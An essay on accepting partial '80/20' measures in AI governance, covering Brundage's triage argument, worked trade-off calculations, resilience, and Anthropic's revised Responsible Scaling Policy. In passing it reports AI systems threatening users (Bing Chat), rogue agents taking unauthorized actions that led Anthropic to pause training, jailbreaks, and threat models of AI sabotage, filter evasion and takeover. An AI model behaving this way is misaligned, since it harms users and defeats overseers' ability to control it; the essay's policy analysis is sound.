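# Accepting imperfect "80/20" measures in AI governance

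## What the 80/20 argument says

AI governance is the work of limiting the harm that artificial intelligence can do, through laws, company policies and technical safeguards. These harms range from fraud and lost jobs to biological weapons built with an AI model's help and AI systems that escape human control. No known method would prevent all of them, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now release new ones every few weeks or months. Some people who work on the problem have therefore stopped aiming for complete control. They want governments and companies to adopt partial measures, which are rules or safeguards that will predictably miss some of their targets, as long as these remove most of the danger and take no more money or effort than somebody will actually spend. This is usually called the 80/20 approach, after the rule of thumb that 20% of the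 effort often produces 80% of the result. The numbers are figurative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

Miles Brundage's *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* applied the phrase to all of AI policy in early 2026, ahead of that year's US congressional elections. Brundage once led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In late 2024 he had called for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, because he expected AI to outperform people in nearly every kind of mental work within a few years. No such regulation came, and he now argued that the best outcome still available was to mitigate 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort that would have been made if AI had progressed more slowly and the work had started earlier. He was not sure that even this was possible.

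He most wants to prevent three things: an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by rogue AI, and stable totalitarian rule over the whole world. He expects society to only partly avoid a longer list of disasters, including an unjust economic transition that drives people to suicide, widespread addiction to AI, a rushed overhaul of schools, terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions, and AI-backed dictatorships that last for decades in a few countries. Most of the bad events one could name would still be possible under such a policy. His 80% therefore makes sense only as a share of expected harm, in which billions of deaths count far more than thousands, and not as a share of incidents.

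Brundage sorts companies in the same way. There are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI developers for every risk, so he would have them examine only the top few dozen, or fewer, closely for a narrow set of dangers. He worries about whether the seventh most capable company is managing its risks properly, but he would leave out the seventieth, even though he grants that it may be dangerous too within a year or so.

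He considers some measures too weak to accept. He faulted the state AI laws of 2025 because a developer can comply by publishing a poor safety policy that no outsider checks. Critics of the 80/20 approach call a partial measure a "half measure" when it is too weak for the risk and may still pass for a solution. Legal scholars have since developed this complaint against disclosure laws.

Brundage gives several reasons why imperfect safeguards might be enough. Most people do not want to kill everyone, so the protections do not have to be quite as good. AI companies have a selfish interest in not losing control of their own systems. He also thinks AI safety is easier than some pessimists claim, and expects that many people will put AI to good use without being forced to and that AI itself will speed up defensive work and safety research. He offers no data for these judgements, and they are not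 equally strong. The point about human motives applies to deliberate misuse but not to accidents. The point about self-interest is in tension with his own warning that companies in a hurry cut corners, which he illustrates with the Bhopal chemical disaster and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### Useful rules and passable rules

Researchers in AI governance describe a usefulness-feasibility trade-off, in which the measures that would reduce risk most tend to be the least likely to come into force. Suppose a company can choose between two safety standards. Under the first, outside auditors examine it intensively every quarter, and it may not begin a training run above a certain size without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the second, its own staff conduct the audits largely as they see fit and tell an outside body about anything they judge dangerous. Almost any company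 would prefer the second standard, which protects the public less.

Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, found the same trade-off in the vote counts after the American elections of November 2026. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks it could get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He doubts that a strong bill could reach those totals at present levels of concern, unless its sponsors diluted it until it was of little use.

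The trade-off has exceptions. Companies want to protect their models from thieves for commercial reasons, so security requirements can be both useful and easy to pass. Wiblin expects support in both parties for forcing developers to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that safer development doesn't generally have to be slower. They recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term and looking for proposals that cut risk while hardly hindering innovation. Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues list such proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. To qualify, a measure must have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. It must also target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and it must not put cautious companies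 at a disadvantage. They set no minimum for how much risk a measure should remove, so the measures that qualify may reduce risk only slightly.

A measure's feasibility can itself cause harm. If several bodies publish competing safety standards, companies will lean towards the least demanding, other things being equal. A measure that is easy to adopt and achieves little may amount to safety-washing, the appearance of caution without the substance. A weak measure can also crowd out a stronger one later, because adopting it uses up political will and relieves the pressure on companies. In 2026 Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described how this could happen in Congress. If a bill on chatbots and child safety passed, politicians could tell voters that they had acted on AI, while cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and job losses remained in partisan deadlock.

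An invented example shows how much a weak rule must crowd out a strict one before passing the weak rule is a mistake. In the example, legislators can certainly pass a weak rule that cuts risk by 10%. A strict rule has a 20% chance of passing later and would cut risk by 80% in total, whether or not the weak rule is already in place.

| Course of action | Chance that the strict rule passes | Expected cut in risk |
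|---|---|---|
| Hold out for the strict rule | 20% | 0.20 × 80% = 16% |
| Pass the weak rule first, with no crowding out | 20% | 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24% |
| Pass the weak rule first, with heavy crowding out | 5% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% |

The two options break even when *q*, the chance of passing the strict rule later, satisfies 80*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 16, which gives a *q* of about 8.6%. On these numbers, the weak rule can reduce the strict rule's chance by more than half and still be worth passing. More generally, let *w* be the cut from the weak rule, *s* the cut from the strict rule, and *p* the strict rule's chance of passing if everyone holds out for it. Passing the weak rule first is better whenever *q* is greater than (*ps* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

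The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the strict rule had less than a 12.5% chance to begin with, the weak rule would be the better choice even if it eliminated any chance of passing the strict one. If the weak rule cut risk by only 2%, the break-even chance would rise to about 18%, and a modest amount of crowding out would make the weak rule a mistake. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of partial measures depends on these quantities, and nobody has good estimates of them.

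Passing a weak rule might also raise the chance of a strict one later. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, takes this view of state legislation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wants "meaningful action over policy perfection" and hopes that states will converge on common safeguards, which Congress can then write into national law. In the example, if passing the weak rule first raised the chance of a strict one later from 20% to 30%, the value of passing it would rise to 31%. OpenAI would have to obey these rules, and the pull towards undemanding standards would lead us to expect a company to favour imperfect first steps. However, Lehane calls for mandatory federal requirements, and OpenAI now backs some state bills that it previously declined to endorse. He attributes the change to a recent jump in what AI models can do.

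Outside events can change the odds of a strict rule passing more than either camp does. Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model with extraordinary hacking abilities, suddenly interested powerful people in Washington who had paid little attention to advanced AI. David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead official on AI, accepted that such a model should not be released to the public as soon as it was ready. Someone who holds out for a strict rule is partly counting on such shocks. But Ball had feared that a shock would cause panic and lead to much harsher regulation than he thinks necessary, so a strict rule passed in a hurry might not be the one its advocates wanted.

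### Acting before the evidence is in

One reason to accept incomplete protections is that political will is weak. Another is that nobody yet knows what a complete set would contain, and finding out may take longer than AI developers are prepared to wait.

Holden Karnofsky wrote *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He observed that established industries manage risks they can define. American nuclear regulators estimate the probabilities of a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for trials that measure effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. To assess the risk that AI could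 help someone develop biological weapons, an assessor would need to know which steps of the work a model could assist, how much it would help each type of attacker, how to recognise a model with that ability, and how to stop people from tricking it or stealing it. In 2024 there were no past incidents to count and no models that clearly posed the danger. Solid answers might arrive only after such models existed and the risk was already real.

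Karnofsky proposed that companies develop safety practices the way they develop software, by releasing an early version and improving it. He thought it unrealistic to hold back AI development until risk management can give high assurance, as some people want, or to hold back regulation until the science has matured, as others want, since maturity could take decades. The practice he had in mind was the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a given protection if an AI model reaches a given ability. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in 2024, listed abilities to test for, including the full automation of opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. The company called the document exploratory and said it expected to change it a great deal. OpenAI labelled its own framework "Beta". Karnofsky conceded that commitments like these were vague and thinly justified,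 but thought the realistic alternative was no risk management at all for the time being. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they had left open.

The comparison with software has limits. A faulty app usually does little lasting damage, and its users complain within hours. A policy against biological attacks may produce no feedback for years, whether it works or not, and the first clear sign of failure could be the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Revisions can also weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it. According to Karnofsky, companies had published few revisions of any kind as of December 2024.

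Governments find this sort of iteration harder because every amendment reopens the political fight, so Karnofsky's suggestions for them are modest. Legislators could require companies to have risk management practices with certain broad features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to the companies. They could set up expert institutes with limited powers and give them more later if they earn trust. They could also give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms and let judges decide particular cases.

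*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) made a related argument against officials and researchers who want strong evidence before any regulation. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on the grounds that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is valuable but argue that a government that waits for it may never get it.

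One obstacle is that developers hold much of the relevant information. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company fixed the product without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, so a policy that follows the existing research will neglect them. Unprecedented failures are the hardest case, because the record looks clean until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

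Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about AI risks can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, which generate information and usually cost much less. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals, while the United States and the United Kingdom had met one each, by setting up a government AI institute.

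Compulsion matters to this scheme because companies otherwise have a reason to keep thin records. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, since the documents can turn up in court. A careless company has more to fear if developers must write the documents, outsiders can read them, and judges can compare them with those of competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar rationale in June 2026 for his company's support of state disclosure laws. He argued that detailed rules written too early risked imposing pointless paperwork and missing the most important dangers, whereas disclosure would provide the evidence for better-aimed laws later.

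A disclosure rule does not stop anyone from building anything. If it does not reduce risk at all when it takes effect, the break-even chance in the worked example rises from about 8.6% to 20%, the same chance the strict rule had to begin with. The rule's value then depends entirely on whether it makes stricter action more or less likely. Casper and colleagues expect it to make stricter action more likely. They respond to the objection that paperwork is a slippery slope to heavier regulation by saying that any stricter rules would come about because the information had persuaded policymakers. That is reasonable if the documents contain what policymakers need, but unchecked documents that companies write about themselves may reassure people instead.

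### What has to be true for 80/20 to work

The 80/20 argument depends on risk falling more or less smoothly as effort rises, so that a less thorough safeguard still provides a good share of the protection for less effort. This is plausible for some dangers and wrong for others. A filter that blocks each request for help with a weapon with 80% probability, independently of the others, removes 80% of the risk from someone who tries once. If someone tries twenty times, at least one request gets through with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so the filter removes only about 1% of the risk. With a filter that blocks 99% of requests, the same person would have about an 18% chance of success. Most of the protection against a persistent person therefore comes from improving the filter beyond 80%, which an 80/20 approach skips.

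The value of an imperfect safeguard therefore depends heavily on who, or what, is trying to get past it. If Brundage is right that few people want mass death, and if most of those few are neither skilled nor patient, the curve is fairly smooth and mediocre protection does a lot of good. A capable AI system that worked against its overseers could easily make thousands of attempts, so a safeguard against it would have to be very reliable. People who think only a near-complete halt to frontier development would be enough generally have this kind of opponent in mind. Using several safeguards together, known as defence in depth, blocks a larger share of attempts, provided the safeguards do not all share a weakness.

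The argument also requires the neglected part of the risk to be the smaller part. Imagine a country that, without safeguards, would have 100 AI accidents in a decade, each killing ten people, and a 1% chance of one catastrophe that kills a million. The accidents account for 1,000 expected deaths and the catastrophe for 10,000. A rule that prevents 80 of the 100 accidents is an 80/20 measure by number of accidents, but it removes only 800 of the 11,000 expected deaths, about 7%. A rule that prevents no accidents but halves the chance of catastrophe removes 5,000, about 45%, although after ten years its sponsors would most likely have no visible benefit to point to.

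Brundage tries to address this problem by putting the worst outcomes first, but legislatures may not do the same. The chatbot bill in Congress concerns a harm that voters can see, and Casper and colleagues give good reasons to expect research to favour harms that are easy to measure. A government that adopts whatever is feasible could therefore prevent most visible incidents and still leave most of the expected harm in place. Auditing the leading companies, as Brundage proposes, would likewise do little good if most of the danger comes from a less careful developer outside that group.

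### The case for resilience

Some researchers think both sides of this dispute pay too much attention to AI models and the companies that build them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad range of defences that includes work on the models themselves. They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures, and that it should become the central one. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, in which case safety cannot depend on keeping such models away from people who would misuse them.

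The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, rather than as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In May 2026, in their newsletter of the same name, they compared controls on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military force. It has worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are common knowledge, and a hostile state can match the leading models within months. A policy that relies on a single chokepoint fails when someone gets past it, whereas resilience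 spreads the defences across society.

In practice, the two camps want many of the same things. Brundage says the opportunities governments missed in 2025 include cheaper ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, advance orders for vaccines, repairs to widely used open-source software and better protection for critical infrastructure. All of these would help whichever model an attacker used. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every control on developers. They object most to restrictions that rest on predicted harms, burden companies for the acts of others and bypass ordinary lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and possibly useful, because it could give defenders time to prepare. The two camps disagree mainly about where to spend scarce money and political effort first.

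Resilience has its own timing problem. Kapoor and his co-authors hold that organisations change slowly and that this will delay AI's effects on the economy. The same slowness delays defences at hospitals and water companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. A resilient society is also little help against the outcomes at the top of Brundage's list, such as a takeover by rogue AI, after which there may be no chance to recover.

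Governments have also been slow to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because the federal government is rigid and politicians find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes across society. Brundage notes that in 2025 the United States and other countries made deep cuts to public health programmes that would have helped them withstand a pandemic, whether or not AI contributed to it.

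## Anthropic's safety policy and the dropped commitment to pause

The if-then commitments that Karnofsky recommended have been tried longest at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. For more than two years the policy included a promise to stop developing more capable models if Anthropic could not protect them well enough. In February 2026 the company gave up that promise in its general form and made weaker ones that it expected to keep.

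### How the old policy worked

The policy matched levels of ability with sets of required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to complete them once it knew more about what such models could do. If a model was going to reach the next level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

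The commitment to pause had an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader: if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to act. At least one competitor was always likely to be less careful, so the promise was weakest when the public would most want to rely on it. The clause was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

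Karnofsky had worked out the basic idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that voluntary pauses were never a core aim. He wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal allowed an escape clause too, but a company that used it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

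Anthropic reached its first hard threshold in May 2025. It could no longer argue convincingly that its models would be of little use to an amateur trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate on the filters, as did the partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a public goal it would have been embarrassed to miss, but he is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

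The security half of ASL-3 is a less flattering example. In the same month, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic loosened the rule in the month it took effect.

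### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic justified its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what every frontier developer does. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It split its old requirements into a list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list of measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

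| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
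| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the results | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states, nor malicious employees, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

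Anthropic gave up stronger safeguards that it had promised for later, without lowering any that it already had. People had generally understood the higher safety levels to require protecting model weights from the hackers of hostile states, roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. This protection is now only a recommendation. Version 3.0 also drops the old policy's earlier threshold for automated research, which a model would have reached once it could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. At that point the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

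Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it is about to develop a model of the kind in the table's last row and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them. The company admits it will often lack the information to know whether either applies. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors lagged behind, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

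To make up for the lost commitments, the company offers more information. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable, and it grades its own progress on them. The goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must both approve the report.

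Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold. Karnofsky defends requiring review so late by arguing that suitable reviewers are scarce and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable one, because it could not easily argue about confidential details in public.

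### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change a month later, and led the work on version 3.0. He knows more about how the old policy worked than any outside critic, but he also has a financial interest in the company through his marriage to its president, which he has disclosed.

His starting point is close to the 80/20 approach. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", though he says he does not value business goals for their own sake. He thinks burdensome requirements with modest benefits backfire because they use up the time of the employees who care most about safety, lead others to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and turn people against safety work in general. He also rejects the idea that disaster is nearly certain unless companies adopt far better protections than anyone is now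 on track for. If it were true, small improvements would be worth almost nothing and the rest of his argument would not matter much.

Karnofsky next argues that a binding promise helps only if the people making it correctly foresee what will be useful, which he now thinks is harder than he once did. In his experience, the best targets are ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak protection target turned out to be. With ASL-4, however, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to make the models safe from state-backed attackers by then without a halt that might last for years. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline never arrived. He compares this to running a 5K, which he does faster when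 he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

A target that nobody can meet also biases judgements about whether it has been met. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which would have done the company enormous harm and, Karnofsky believes, brought the public little benefit. He felt strong pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on schedule. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Outsiders cannot check that, but the incentive is plausible and would be at least as strong at a company that cared less about safety.

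The last part of the defence concerns what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. The designers of these policies had imagined that tests would one day show a model to be dangerous, and that the company could then stop and persuade governments to act. Anthropic found instead that the grey zone may last a long time. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot claim that they are harmless. More convincing evidence requires laboratory trials with human volunteers, and Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that the results were ambiguous, partly because better models come out before the trials finish. More than nine months after the company switched on ASL-3, Karnofsky still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that a company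 that paused under these conditions would seem to be sounding a false alarm, and that competitors close behind it would use the pause to raise money and recruit.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause would work as an alarm, but a weaker argument against caution. Anthropic was already in the grey zone in May 2025, and it introduced stricter safeguards because it could not show that the risk was low. Those safeguards were manageable, whereas the ones for the next level might have made it lose its place among the leading companies. Because the danger was uncertain in both cases, Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on cost and competition. Version 3.0 keeps the burden of proof on the developer where protection is manageable, and only recommends it elsewhere.

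Karnofsky thinks no voluntary policy, including the new one, could keep the risk low, and he concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Risk Report. The approach depends on having employees who take it seriously. He also thinks a unilateral pause could one day be the right decision, but he doubts that anyone can write down the conditions for it in advance.

### Lost trust and self-grading

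Many people had relied on the old promise. One reader commented on Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. This reader had argued for years that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would rewrite the standard before having to meet it. The reader said employees had dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally, even though it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

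In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises and so made later agreements harder, both among AI companies and between companies and governments. He credits it with announcing the change before the promise came due. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust its intentions.

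Williams and Freund worry less about the pause itself, which they had never thought likely, but they think the promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They expect that if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway, the public reaction will be much milder than a pause would have caused. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap, board approval before the release of very capable models, or support for new organisations that could review its reports. These steps are fairly cheap and do not depend on competitors, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

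They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding Risk Reports or Roadmaps. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he does not believe any frontier developer would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy. He hopes outsiders will compare the companies' reports and shame the worst performers, but says how well that works depends on how much people care about AI risk.

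Anthropic's reasoning also implies that it has a duty to push for rules that bind every AI company, since it holds that being careful alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage. Williams and Freund found its efforts to do so weaker than that reasoning required. Karnofsky expects the new policy to send legislators a mixed message. They may conclude that the industry-wide recommendations aren't serious, since no company plans to follow them alone, or that governments cannot leave safety to the companies. He thinks there is some truth in both conclusions.

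Despite these complaints, Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They also value the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and they say no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in as structured a way. The Roadmap has concrete near-term goals, whereas Anthropic never properly defined ASL-4. Existing safeguards stay in place, and the promise to match competitors' better safeguards could raise standards.

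They do not consider that Anthropic could have kept a strict promise but made it smaller, for example by committing to a fixed delay of a few weeks before each major release, or to an outside review of every Risk Report. Competition makes an open-ended pause very damaging for a company, but it doesn't rule out a short, predictable one.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations it had listed, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in a public report, but it replaced its promise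 to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance with a requirement to show it to at least 200 employees. For new biological weapons, Anthropic originally set the threshold at significant help towards a disaster far worse than COVID-19. Since May the disaster need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a type of expert of whom only hundreds exist.

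The threshold for automated research changed most. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally grow 9-fold in effective scale each year, they would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

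In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

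This was less than nine months after it had dropped the promise to pause. The threshold was adapted from the old policy's highest threshold for AI research, the kind for which Karnofsky had seen no way to get adequate security in time. The definitions differ, so Anthropic would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold. If it had, it would have had to pause or use the escape clause. Under the current policy, it must carry out its plans for security research, logging and testing, and obtain an outside review of its reports on them.

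Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. The November statement fits his prediction, since the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast rather than proof from its current models. But companies that sell shares face legal penalties for hiding important facts, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the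 causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too.

### Pauses without a promise

The weaker promises have a fairly good record so far. One goal in the Roadmap was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success when it set the goal, so it was not a formality, although the company also judged the result itself. METR's reviews likewise began before the policy required outside review.

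Anthropic has held back some of its own work. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after security incidents in July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

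In February Karnofsky had expected a unilateral pause to make Anthropic look deluded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. This is weak evidence against him, because OpenAI had also paused some training and the summer's incidents had changed the political climate, as he had said might happen. Six weeks is also much shorter than the years he thought security against states might take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

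These pauses offer no protection against a company deciding under commercial pressure not to pause, which is the danger strict promises exist to prevent. The old promise offered some protection, but only to the extent that Anthropic would have kept it. Suppose a strict promise would cut the risk from a company's models by 60% and has a 10% chance of still being in force when it is needed, while a modest promise would cut the risk by 15% and has a 90% chance. The expected cut is 6% for the strict promise and 13.5% for the modest one. The strict promise would be better only if its chance of still being in force were above 22.5%.

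That calculation leaves out the effect on everyone else. A legislator who believes in the full 60% has little reason to pass a law, so a strict promise that the company will not keep can prevent a rule that would have worked. A modest promise does less harm of this kind if the company openly calls it insufficient, as Anthropic does by publishing its recommendations for the industry next to its own plans. But strict promises can achieve something before anyone tests them. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters while the old policy was in force, and Karnofsky gives the policy much of the credit.

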